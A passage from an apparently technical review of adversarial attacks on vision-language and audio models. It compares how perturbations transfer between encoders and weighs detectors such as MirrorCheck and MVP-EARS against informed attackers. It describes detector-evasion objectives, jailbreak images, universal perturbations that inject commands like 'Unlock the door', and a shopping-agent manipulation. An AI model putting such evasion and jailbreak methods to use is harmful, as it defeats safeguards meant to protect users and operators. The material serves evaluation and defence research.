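### MirrorCheck against an informed attacker

MirrorCheck compares a picture with one generated from its caption. Fares and colleagues tested its randomised version, which makes the comparison with randomly chosen, slightly noisy encoders. Their attacker knew the protected model, the picture generator and all ten encoders in the pool, which belonged to the CLIP and OpenCLIP families.

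Fares and colleagues' attacker wanted both to make the model produce a chosen caption and to make the encoders treat the input and the redrawn picture as similar. The gradient cannot pass through a caption because captions consist of separate words, so the researchers trained a small network on 34,000 pairs of internal vectors to stand in for that step. They also averaged over the generator's randomness and the noise in the encoders.

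They computed perturbations for ten image-target pairs, with 100 steps and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and averaged the results over three runs. Detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders and low or medium noise, and it exceeded 98% at every noise level with seven or more encoders. At the highest noise level, accuracy rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten.

Ten images are too few to support a figure like 98%. Even if MirrorCheck caught all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence (one-sided), because a detector that misses 26% of attacks would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.049). If each run had used different images, 30 catches out of 30 would still allow a miss rate of up to 9.5%. Thirty decisions also cannot produce an average of 99%, so that figure probably comes from checking the same images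 repeatedly. Repeated checks reduce the uncertainty from the detector's random choice of encoders, but they cannot show how MirrorCheck would do on other images.

MirrorCheck did much worse in a second test, where the attacker used a somewhat different objective and MirrorCheck used between one and five CLIP encoders. When the attacker knew all of them, accuracy was 0.55 with one encoder and 0.75 with five. Adding noise to the weights changed these figures to 0.50 and 0.85. Guessing would also give 0.50 if half the images were clean, though Fares and colleagues call this accuracy high. The attacker's knowledge mattered with a single encoder, since accuracy was 0.90 when the attacker had to use a substitute for it.

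This second test was probably small too. Fares and colleagues do not give the number of images, but every result is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be with 20 images. An accuracy of 0.85 would then mean 17 correct decisions, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 62% to 97%. With five noisy encoders, accuracy was 0.90 when the attacker did not know one of them and 0.80 when the attacker did not know two. Accuracy should be higher when the attacker knows less, so the drop is most likely due to chance.

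It is also unclear how often the informed attack misled the protected model. Fares and colleagues measured how similar the model's captions were to the ones the attacker wanted. The average similarity was 0.73 for an ordinary attack and 0.60 to 0.67 for the informed ones. Evading the detector seems to have reduced the attacker's control over the caption, which counts in MirrorCheck's favour. But they don't report the similarity between unrelated captions, so 0.60 could mean that the model described the attacker's target or something else.

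This gap also makes the low accuracy figures harder to interpret. If a perturbation leaves the caption correct, the generator redraws the original scene and MirrorCheck accepts the image. The test counts this as a missed attack, even though the perturbation did no harm. Some of the misses in the second test may be of this kind, so the accuracy of 0.50 may understate how well MirrorCheck works.

Fares and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a contradiction, because a caption that differs greatly from the picture leads to a redrawn picture that also differs greatly. A person comparing the two pictures would see the difference, but the detector compares their embeddings, which a perturbation can change. One attack on a CLIP encoder did this even in the tests against attackers unaware of the detector.

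### Response profiles against an informed attacker

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector classifies an image by its scores on 70 general prompts. They also tested it against attacks that took the detector into account. For comparison, the table includes results from the ordinary tests with the most similar encoder. All figures are ROC-AUC.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, unaware | CIFAR-10, informed | STL-10, unaware | STL-10, informed |
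|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |
| Average | 99.5% | 79.3% | 98.6% | 83.8% |

The chance that a random attacked image looks less suspicious than a random clean one thus rose from about 0.5% to 21% on CIFAR-10, and from 1.4% to 16% on STL-10. The attacker's knowledge may not account for the whole increase, because the tests with an informed attacker also used different sample sizes and a variant of the encoder called ViT-B/16-quickgelu.

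Informed attacks weaken the detector more in practice than the ROC-AUC figures suggest. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report how many informed attacks the detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume that the suspicion scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width. An ROC-AUC of 98.7% then corresponds to catching 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, close to the 92.85% they measured in an ordinary test of projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10. Under the same assumption, the 82.4% for the informed version of the attack corresponds to catching about 37%. In the example service with a million images a day, the detector would still raise about 50,000 false alarms but catch about 37 of the 100 attacks instead of 93.

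Even this may be optimistic, because the paper gives few details of the attack. It states that the procedure includes "detector-aware optimization", but doesn't give the objective, the weight for evasion or the number of steps. It also doesn't report how many of the images still misled the protected model. A determined attacker might do better by targeting the image embedding. The 70 scores and 41 of the 43 features depend only on that embedding, and only the two stability features need altered copies of the image. If a perturbation gave an image nearly the same embedding as some ordinary picture, nearly all 41 features would look ordinary. An attacker may not be able to get that close within the perturbation budget, but a convincing test would have to include an attempt.

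The two stability features, which helped most in the ordinary tests, assume that small disturbances change a model's response to an attacked image more than its response to a clean one. The detector by Roth and colleagues relies on the same assumption, and the 2020 attack on it showed that an attacker can remove this difference, at least when the disturbance is noise and the model is a standard classifier.

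Response profiles still did better than the older methods based on embedding geometry, which averaged 65% to 75% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far rightly computed separate attacks for each detector, but the ranking then depends on how good each attack was. A distance to the nearest clean embeddings is much easier to include in an attack's objective than 43 features from a network of prompts. If the attack on the more complicated detector was weaker, part of that detector's lead came from the weaker attack.

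### What randomness and more encoders add

The 2017 dropout detector is still the best evidence that randomness can help. An informed attacker needed a perturbation about five times as large on CIFAR-10, because the attack had to work on many random versions of the network. Carlini and Wagner point out that this made attacking the detector with full access nearly as hard as attacking it through a copy. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work, especially if someone found a way to stop perturbations from transferring.

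That condition also applies to randomly chosen encoders. If a perturbation fools most encoders in the pool, it does not matter which ones the detector picks. In the simplified linear model, fooling ten encoders with perpendicular gradients takes a perturbation only about 3.2 times as large as fooling one, and related encoders should take less. The ten in MirrorCheck's test all came from CLIP-style training. Fares and colleagues also had two conventional image classifiers, which may respond quite differently, but did not use them in this test.

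Their best results are not evidence for random choice either, because accuracy was highest when the detector used all ten encoders in the pool, which left nothing to choose at random. Either averaging over more encoders raised accuracy, or the attack was too weak to defeat ten encoders in 100 steps. A longer attack could distinguish between these explanations. In the second test, the noise in the weights raised accuracy by 0.10 with two to five encoders and lowered it by 0.05 with one. If each of those tests had 20 images, these are differences of two images and one image.

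Random defences, like secret keys, are weaker when an attacker can try repeatedly. Another defence in the 2020 study was a classifier that makes random draws each time it reads an image. It misread 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the classifier misread it. MirrorCheck might have the same problem unless the service limits attempts or keeps a record of flagged images.

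There is reasonable evidence that an attacker needs larger perturbations, or more computation, to get past a varied and randomised set of encoders, but no good evidence for a detection rate near 98%. The test of MirrorCheck used gradient approximation and averaging, as good practice requires. However, Roth and colleagues also averaged over their detector's randomness when they tested it, and an attack with a better objective later reduced its detection rate to zero. By Tramèr's theorem, reliable detection of perturbations of 8/255 would imply a model that classifies images about as reliably under perturbations half that size, which was beyond the best classifiers he knew of.

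### What a convincing test would include

A failed attack is evidence that a detector works only if the attack was strong. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest objective that covers the whole system, and checking that improving the objective makes the attack more successful. They also recommend trying several search methods, because some that use only the system's outputs work where gradient-based methods fail. One defence kept 50% accuracy against a gradient attack of 20 to 40 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.16% against an attack of 100 steps that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Fares and colleagues do not say how many draws they averaged per step.

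Attacks computed only on a surrogate model are no substitute for attacks that target the detector itself. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best surrogate attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claimed robustness below about 50%.

Evaluators can check that an attack works properly by raising the perturbation budget. With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so the attack should succeed almost every time. If it keeps failing, the search is faulty. Plotting success against budget also shows how much protection a detector adds, which testing at a single budget of 8/255 cannot show.

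For every budget, testers should report the share of attempts that both mislead the protected model and get past the detector. Carlini and Wagner also ask for the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, tests on more than one kind of image, and public code. Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for a service that receives few attacks, as calculated earlier. The clean images should include the documents and screenshots that people send to the service.

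The test also needs enough images. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of attacks, it has to catch 59 out of 59. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it has to catch 299 out of 299. This would be slow but feasible for MirrorCheck. If each of 100 steps took as long as a full check, about 15 seconds, one image would take 25 minutes and 299 images about five days on a single graphics processor. Averaging ten random draws per step would take ten times as long, but a group could split the work across several processors.

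Finally, someone other than the developers should run the attack, as in the 2017 and 2020 studies.

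## Controlled comparisons of transfer between image encoders

An attacker without access to a screen can compute a perturbation on another encoder, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers. Researchers measure how often perturbations transfer by attacking open models whose encoders they can choose or swap. Their results range from no measurable transfer to nearly complete transfer. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacker's goal, how closely the encoders are related and how many surrogates the attacker uses.

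### Four encoders in one model

Malik and colleagues built four versions of LLaVA, each with a different encoder. One uses the standard CLIP encoder, and the other three use encoders that went through adversarial training. In this kind of training, developers perturb the training images to cause errors and train the network to give correct outputs anyway. FARE, one of the three, is the CLIP encoder after a round of adversarial training that also kept its embeddings close to the original's. The other two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, are two sizes of a separate design. Their developers trained them on perturbed images from the start, first with captions from the web and then on ImageNet.

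For each version, Malik and colleagues computed perturbations that degrade the answer without steering it toward a particular output, and gave the perturbed images to the other versions. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. On clean images, the scores were 126 with CLIP, 118 with FARE, 108 with AdvXL-H and 110 with AdvXL-G. The table shows how much of its clean score each version lost at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

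| Perturbation computed on | Loss with CLIP | Loss with FARE | Loss with AdvXL-H | Loss with AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| FARE | 65% | 84% | 3% | 5% |
| AdvXL-H | 12% | 18% | 59% | 14% |
| AdvXL-G | 10% | 15% | 14% | 58% |

Perturbations computed on FARE cut the CLIP version's score from 126 to 45. Perturbations computed on CLIP cut the CLIP version's own score to 2 but lowered the FARE version's only from 118 to 114. The pattern was the same for question answering, where FARE's perturbations cut the CLIP version's accuracy from 76% to 44%, while CLIP's lowered the FARE version's only from 66.7% to 66.3%.

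Malik and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer well within the CLIP group and within the AdvXL group, but poorly between groups. Their scores only partly support this. Within the CLIP group, transfer was high in only one direction. On captions, perturbations computed on AdvXL-H did slightly more damage to FARE than to AdvXL-G, the encoder most closely related to AdvXL-H. On questions, each other's perturbations reduced the accuracy of the two AdvXL versions by 8% to 9%, while the CLIP and FARE versions lost 3% to 6%. The question results fit the conclusion better, but each test used 500 images, so differences of a few points may be chance.

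The one-way transfer probably comes from adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues traced many perturbations to faint patterns that a small change can reverse, and adversarial training makes an encoder rely less on such patterns. A perturbation that fools FARE therefore has to change stronger features, which CLIP also uses, while one computed on CLIP can exploit faint patterns that have less effect on FARE. If so, an adversarially trained encoder is a good surrogate for attacking an ordinary one, but not the reverse.

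Similarity between two encoders' embeddings of clean pictures did not predict whether perturbations would transfer between them. In another test, Malik and colleagues converted AdvXL's embeddings into CLIP's with a single matrix. The converted embeddings were good enough to label pictures by comparison with CLIP's text embeddings, but perturbations made against CLIP lowered the AdvXL versions' caption scores by less than 1%.

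Sharing a language model made little difference either. All four versions started from Vicuna-7B, and the attack followed gradients through the whole model. Perturbations computed through the CLIP version harmed only that version, although any that exploited Vicuna should have harmed all four. However, each copy of Vicuna had further training with its own encoder, so the copies were no longer identical when attacked.

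### Jailbreak images in more than 40 models

Jailbreak images transferred even less. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reported attacks on more than 40 open models. Researchers later tried to explain the low transfer by distinguishing data-space attacks from representation-space attacks.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimised each image to make harmful but useful answers more likely across many harmful requests. Their stated objective has no perturbation budget. They attacked 30 models one at a time. Each model used CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP with DINOv2 to encode images, and a language model from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral or Gemma family. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, then rated the answers.

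Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against in fewer than 500 steps. It had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, including on requests left out of the optimisation, but did not jailbreak any model outside the group. Jailbreaking all eight took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

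Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where transfer should be easier, and found two partial exceptions:

- They took four models that had started from identical weights, one trained on a basic dataset and the others on the same data plus more. An image computed on the first raised the rate of harmful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.
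- They attacked one model after a single pass through its training data and tried the image on later copies of the same model. It worked less well the longer training had continued. After three passes the rate was about 40%, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.

In a third test, a jailbreak did not transfer between two models, although they had started from identical weights. Developers can train the projector and the language model together, or train the projector alone first and then both. An image that jailbroke a model trained the first way had no effect on one trained the second way. Schaeffer and colleagues describe both procedures as leaving the encoder unchanged, so both models should have computed the same embedding from the image. The attack failed after the encoder, so a shared encoder isn't enough for a jailbreak to transfer.

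Attacking eight near-copies of a model was much more effective. In most cases, the resulting image also jailbroke a ninth near-copy almost as well as possible. The exception was again the model with two-stage training. Few attackers would have eight near-copies of a closed model. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

They suggested that vision-language models may resist transferred attacks better than language models or image classifiers do, but stressed that they were not claiming such attacks were impossible. Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that text jailbreaks do transfer between vision-language models, and other experiments showed that adversarial images can also transfer when the goal is to spoil or change a model's description of the image. The 2024 result is best read as evidence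 about optimised jailbreak images on open models of that time.

### Universal perturbations from up to 64 encoders

The most successful of these image attacks drew on a large number of public encoders. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one fixed perturbation *d* that spoils any image on any CLIP-type encoder. It minimises the average of

cos( *fᵢ*(*x* + *d*), *fᵢ*(*x*) )

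over many images *x* and surrogates *fᵢ*, so it moves each embedding away from its original direction. No pixel value may change by more than 12/255, a budget half as large again as the 8/255 that Malik and colleagues used.

Running 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the algorithm works with a few at a time. It picks the encoders with the highest values of

*Rᵢ* + √( 2 ln *n* / *nᵢ* ),

where *Rᵢ* is a running average of how well encoder *i* has resisted the perturbation, *nᵢ* is how often the algorithm has picked that encoder, and *n* is the total number of picks. The first term favours encoders that are hard to fool, and the second gives rarely tried ones a turn. This made the attack cheap. With a pool of 16 surrogates, using one per step took 0.3 days on a graphics processor and did about as well as using all 16 at once, which took 8 days.

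Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the pool, including several CLIP models, a SigLIP and an EVA-CLIP. They define attack success as the share of the clean score that the perturbation removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table shows the average attack success on picture labelling across the nine encoders.

| Surrogates in the pool | Average over eight image collections | ImageNet |
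|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% |

Increasing the number of surrogates from one to 16 raised the average by about 21 points. Doubling the pool to 32 added 4.4 points, and doubling it again to 64 added 2.0. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first 16 surrogates or fewer, and an attacker gains little by collecting every public encoder.

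Transfer also depends on which encoders the attacker uses as surrogates. Convolutional surrogates did poorly against transformers, which process a picture as patches, but transformer surrogates also worked on convolutional encoders. Here too, the encoders that were harder to fool made better surrogates. From a pool of 64 encoders, the algorithm mostly picked transformers, and the ten it picked most often were trained on a variety of datasets.

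Perturbations from outside the CLIP family also transferred. The best older method designed for ordinary image classifiers removed 50.8% of the clean score on the nine encoders, slightly more than the 48.4% removed using a single CLIP-type surrogate. This supports the idea that separately trained networks share features that a perturbation can exploit.

Huang and colleagues also tried the perturbations on four vision-language models whose encoders were not in the pool. On COCO photographs, the models lost 9% to 34% of their caption scores with one surrogate and 29% to 64% with 64 surrogates. LLaVA's loss rose from 9% to 30% and BLIP-2's from 19% to 64%. Adding surrogates did not always strengthen the attack; on one set of questions, MiniGPT-4's loss fell from 6% with one surrogate to 4% with 64. The attack's objective does not include the text these models were trained to write, so the damage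 must have passed from the encoder through the projector to the answer.

All the surrogates and the nine test encoders were trained on captioned images. The results are strong evidence about transfer within this broad group, but they do not show how the perturbations would affect an encoder trained without captions.

### A preliminary comparison of encoder families

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) compared encoder families more directly. They studied shopping agents, which process screenshots of product listings and click on an item. The user asks for the cheapest item, and a dishonest merchant perturbs the picture of an expensive one so that the agent picks it instead. The perturbation raises the probability of a click on that item and moves its embedding towards those of 500 cheap products. The main tests used 200 scenarios and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Without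 an attack, the agents chose the expensive item 4% of the time.

In a supplementary test, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The order is plausible, since EVA-CLIP is the closest relative of CLIP. But Qian and Kang call the test preliminary, and they do not say how many scenarios or which surrogates they used. Even with all 200 scenarios, each figure would have a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, so the gap between SigLIP and InternViT could be due to chance.

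The drop from 82% also probably overstates the effect of changing encoder families. The 82% matches the paper's result for an agent whose model the attacker could fully inspect. If it is the same measurement, the other encoders differ from the first both in family and in whether the attacker had access to them. A fairer comparison would include a second CLIP encoder that the attacker had never used. The test is better evidence that changing families does not stop the attack, since even 39% is about ten times the rate on clean screenshots.

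### Attention to different regions

Perturbations may also transfer less well between encoders that attend to different regions of an image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (February 2026) measured how much encoders agree on which patches matter. It took the most important 20% of patches for each of two encoders, then divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. Identical sets score 1. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 100 share 4 on average and cover 36 in total, for a score of about 0.11.

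SigLIP's overlap was 0.156 with a larger CLIP encoder and 0.095 with a smaller one, about what random choices would produce. LLaVA's overlap with the larger CLIP encoder was only 0.112, although LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder of the same design. LLaVA's map shows what the model attends to while it generates its answer, so the language model must also affect which regions matter.

Another way of finding important regions, which picks the patches that best match the words in a caption of the picture, gave somewhat better agreement. These patches overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.223, about twice the chance level. Hiding them also removed more of the key words from the model's captions than hiding the same number of random patches. *Grounding-Driven Attack* concentrates the perturbation on these patches and reports better transfer than earlier attacks that use only an encoder.

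Differences in where encoders attend can't fully explain poor transfer. Universal perturbations cover the entire image, and they transferred between many CLIP-type encoders. Attention is also an indirect measure of sensitivity, because an encoder may attend little to a patch and still respond strongly when an attacker changes it.

### Why the results differ

Each row of this table describes attacks on models or encoders that the attacker did not use.

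| Study | Attacker's goal | Surrogates | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Spoil the caption | CLIP | Adversarially trained encoders | 0% to 3% of the score lost |
| Malik and colleagues | Spoil the caption | FARE | CLIP, from which FARE was made | 65% lost |
| Huang and colleagues | Spoil the label | 1 to 64 CLIP-type encoders | Nine other encoders trained on captions | 48% to 76% lost |
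| Qian and Kang | Make the agent choose one item | Not named | Three other encoders | 39% to 52% success |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Jailbreak | 1 or 8 varied models | Other models | Little or no effect |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Jailbreak | 8 near-copies | A ninth near-copy | Near the maximum in most cases |

The attacker's goal explains the largest gap. Spoiling a caption is easiest, because any large enough shift in the embedding will do, whatever its direction. As argued earlier, a perturbation meant to cause a chosen error can use features that many encoders share, while a jailbreak may depend on a particular projector and language model. The encoder's family therefore matters a lot for wrong descriptions but much less for jailbreaks, which often fail to transfer even when the encoder is the same.

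Two results for captions and labels still seem to conflict. Malik and colleagues found almost no transfer from a single CLIP encoder, whereas Huang and colleagues found that one surrogate removed nearly half of the clean score. The results probably differ mainly because Malik and colleagues tested adversarially trained targets and Huang and colleagues did not. Huang and colleagues also used a larger budget and a universal perturbation, which may favour features that encoders share because it cannot depend on the details of a single image. The gap is smaller for captions, where their single-surrogate perturbation removed only 9% of LLaVA's score on COCO.

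Adding surrogates helps only if they share something useful with the target. Adding fifteen CLIP-type encoders greatly improved transfer to other encoders of that type. Using eight varied vision-language models did not make jailbreaks more effective against the target, but using eight near-copies of the target made them almost fully effective. An attacker preparing a jailbreak therefore needs surrogates that resemble the target in the components after the encoder as well as in the encoder itself, and public encoders don't include those later components.

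### Choosing an encoder for a screen

These experiments show which encoders are likely to fail together, though none of them ran a screen. Suppose the protected model uses CLIP, and the screen reads each picture with a second encoder and compares the results. In the captioning test by Malik and colleagues, perturbations made using only CLIP would ruin the model's caption but barely affect one based on FARE or AdvXL, so the two readings would differ. Perturbations made using only FARE would cut the captioning score by 65% with CLIP and 84% with FARE, but by only 3% with AdvXL-H. For the screen, an adversarially trained encoder developed separately from the protected model's encoder is thus a better choice than one derived from it.

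These caption scores do not measure whether two encoders make the same error. An untargeted perturbation can cause a dog to be misclassified as a bus by one encoder and as a cake by the other, and comparing their outputs would still flag the image. The tests may therefore overstate how easily an attacker can evade such a comparison.

Keeping the choice of encoder secret offers limited protection if the screen uses an ordinary public encoder trained on captions. Huang and colleagues tested nine encoders that were not used to compute the perturbations, and these encoders still lost about three quarters of their score. An operator could instead choose an adversarially trained encoder or one trained without captions. The evidence is stronger for the first option, although Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training does not protect against other kinds of change, such as patches.

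Using a guard encoder from another family helps much less against an attacker who has both encoders. In the linear model described earlier, fooling eight encoders with perpendicular gradients takes 2.8 times the perturbation needed to fool one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacking eight models together took no more optimisation steps than attacking one, but their objective did not limit the size of the perturbation, so the result does not show whether eight models required larger changes. A guard model with a different encoder and language model would probably be unaffected by an image optimised to jailbreak only the protected model. An attacker who can optimise against both models should expect little extra work from including the guard.

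An adversarially trained encoder makes such an attack harder. With full access and a perturbation budget of 8/255, Malik and colleagues reduced the caption score from 121 to 2 with CLIP and from 109 to 18 with FARE. The score fell from 120 to 53 with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained on perturbed, captioned pictures but not put through the later ImageNet stage. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP's encoder and performs nearly as well on clean photographs.

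The second encoder has to be separate from the model. When Malik and colleagues put CLIP and AdvXL-G into one model, an attack with full access cut the caption score from 126 to 11. Under the same attack, the score was 8 with CLIP alone and 76 with AdvXL-G alone. The model had no step that compared the two encoders, so a successful attack on the weaker one was enough. A separate screen can at least detect disagreement between its encoder and the model's.

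A screen's encoder also has to work well on clean images, or the screen will raise false alarms. On questions about text in unaltered images, accuracy was 43% with CLIP, 31% with FARE and 21% with AdvXL-H. A screen based on AdvXL-H would often give different answers from a CLIP model on unaltered receipts and screenshots. AdvXLCLIP-L reached 39% and a larger version 42%, so training on captions seems to avoid most of this loss of accuracy.

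Screens that look for traces of manipulation need an encoder that the perturbation also affects, so FARE and AdvXL may be poor choices for detecting traces of perturbations computed on CLIP. An operator who also wants a check that relies on an unaffected encoder will need two encoders.

For some tasks, the second check can read only the relevant fact instead of the whole image. Qian and Kang tested a defence for shopping agents that verifies the price before the agent acts. This defence reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 12%, while replacing the encoder with an adversarially trained version of CLIP only reduced it to 58%. The price check also lowered accuracy on clean screenshots from 96% to 88%. Qian and Kang warn that an attacker could then target the software that reads the price.

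## Experiments with audio encoders and speech recognisers

An audio model takes in a waveform, a list of numbers between −1 and 1, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. Software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each pitch in each short slice of time, and an encoder turns the slices into vectors. An audio-language model passes these vectors to a language model, much as a vision-language model does with image vectors, while a speech recogniser turns them into a transcript. Fifteen seconds of sound contain 240,000 values, more than a small input image, so tiny changes can add up as they do in images.

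### Flagging recordings on which recognisers disagree

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, borrowed the idea from software engineering that if several teams write the same program independently, a flaw in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Their detector, MVP-EARS, runs a recording through the protected recogniser and up to three others, and flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much. In one example, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't", but a perturbation made DeepSpeech 0.1.0, an open recogniser, return "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers returned the right sentence, and the next version of DeepSpeech returned "I wish you live".

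Recognisers often write the same sounds as different words, which would cause false alarms. MVP-EARS therefore converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation before comparing them. It scores each pair of codes with the Jaro–Winkler similarity, which runs from 0 for very different strings to 1 for identical ones. For strings of lengths *a* and *b* with *m* matching characters, the basic score is

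( *m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m* ) / 3,

where *t* is half the number of matching characters that are out of order. Strings that begin alike get a bonus. Three extra recognisers give three scores, and a small classifier uses them to label the recording as clean or attacked.

Zeng and colleagues tested their detector on 2,400 clean audiobook recordings and 2,400 attacked ones that had all fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. With three extra recognisers, the detector was 99.88% accurate. It wrongly flagged about one clean recording (0.04%) and missed about five attacks (0.21%). Given one false alarm in 2,400 clean recordings, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. Accuracy was still 99.56% when the only extra recogniser was the next version of DeepSpeech.

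These results are much better than those of the image detectors, probably in part because clear speech has only one correct transcript. When Fares and colleagues compared the answers of five vision-language models, accuracy was at most 70%. But audiobooks are also easy to transcribe. Accuracy fell below 80% when the extra recogniser was Kaldi, which made more mistakes on clean recordings. Noisy phone calls might cause the same problem for any recogniser. MVP-EARS will also probably miss an attack whose command resembles the original words, such as changing "lock the door" to "unlock the door".

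### Attacks that fool several recognisers

MVP-EARS works only if perturbations transfer poorly between recognisers. If one perturbation made all four recognisers return the attacker's command, the transcripts would agree, just as they would for a clean recording of that command. No classifier could then detect the attack from the similarity scores.

Zeng and colleagues tried to make perturbations that transfer by attacking Kaldi first and then using the result as the starting point for an attack on DeepSpeech. The final recordings fooled only DeepSpeech, and the same approach failed on two versions of DeepSpeech. These are weak tests, because nothing in the second stage preserved the effect of the first. Optimising against both recognisers jointly, as in the tests of image detectors, would be a stronger test. In the linear model described earlier, fooling four recognisers with perpendicular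 gradients takes only twice the perturbation needed for one. But Google's and Amazon's recognisers are closed, so an attacker would need surrogates for them or many queries.

Zeng and colleagues had no real recordings that fooled several recognisers, so they simulated the similarity scores such recordings would produce. For each recogniser that a simulated attack fooled, they drew a score from the clean recordings, and for each of the others, from the attacked recordings. The table shows how many attacks the detector caught.

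| Training attacks | Fools the target only | Fools the target and one other | Fools the target and two others | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ones | 99.8% | 99.8% | 30% to 65% | 0.04% |
| Simulated ones that fool the target and two others | 100% | 100% | 98% | 3.5% |

Training on simulated attacks prepared the detector for better attackers, but it raised the false-positive rate from about one clean recording in 2,400 to one in 29, probably because the detector then has to raise an alarm when a single recogniser disagrees, which sometimes happens with clean speech. In a service with a million recordings a day, false alarms would rise from about 400 to 35,000. The simulation also leaves out attacks that fool all four recognisers, which this method cannot detect.

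### Detectors for audio-language models

Other early detectors were also built for speech recognisers. Zeng and colleagues describe one that cuts a recording in two, transcribes each half separately and checks whether the joined transcripts match the transcript of the whole. An attacker can evade it by putting the entire command into one half. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) lists two more detectors, WaveGuard and CS-Detect, as well as a check for video that measures whether the sound and picture are synchronised. It states that no defence algorithms existed against jailbreaks, especially for models that process both sound and video.

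Guard models have since appeared. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes SALMONN-Guard, a multimodal model fine-tuned to filter harmful combinations of sound and text. The survey reports that such filters add delay and remain vulnerable to sophisticated audio perturbations.

Comparing transcripts is a poor defence against some jailbreaks. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) perturbed a spoken question about the weather so that audio-language models produced harmful text, while all six listeners in their test still recognised the question. A separate recogniser might also transcribe the question correctly, and that transcript would contain nothing harmful. The attack targets the model's answer, which would not repeat the question even if it were correct, so the operator has no second transcript to compare. Asking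 the protected model for a transcript might expose the attack, but only if the perturbation also affects transcription.

### One perturbation for many speakers

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, looked for a single perturbation that makes any recording sound like a chosen command to the model. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, which has a language model with 7 billion parameters and the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, a public speech recogniser. They first synthesised a recording of the command and encoded it. They then searched for the perturbation *d* that minimises the average of

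1 − cos( *fₜ*(*x* + *d*), *hₜ* )

over many recordings *x* and all time steps *t*, where *fₜ* is the encoder's vector at step *t* and *hₜ* is the vector for the command at that step. The perturbed recording thus has to follow the command through time, because matching it only on average is not enough. No value of the waveform could change by more than 0.02.

The search used audiobook recordings and never ran the language model. Ziv and colleagues then added each perturbation to 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections. An attempt succeeded only if the model's transcript matched the command, ignoring details such as punctuation. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted common misspellings of the name.

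| Recordings | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | "Hey Qwen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking calls in three accents | 97.7% | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| Difficult audiobook recordings | 94.5% | 89.0% | 79.4% |
| One-second keywords | 85.5% | 93.6% | 61.0% |
| Average | 92.6% | 91.5% | 72.8% |

Random noise within the same limit never succeeded. The attack took about two minutes per thousand search steps on one graphics processor, or about an hour for the full 30,000 steps. An attack through the whole model took seven and a half minutes per thousand steps.

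These results show that an attacker with access only to the encoder can control what the model transcribes. The test counted transcripts rather than actions, so it does not establish that a voice assistant would, for example, unlock a door. Ziv and colleagues argue that the attack threatens other products that reuse the encoder, but they tested only Qwen2-Audio. If a developer has trained a shared encoder further, the perturbation may work less well, as with image encoders.

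### Changing the encoder

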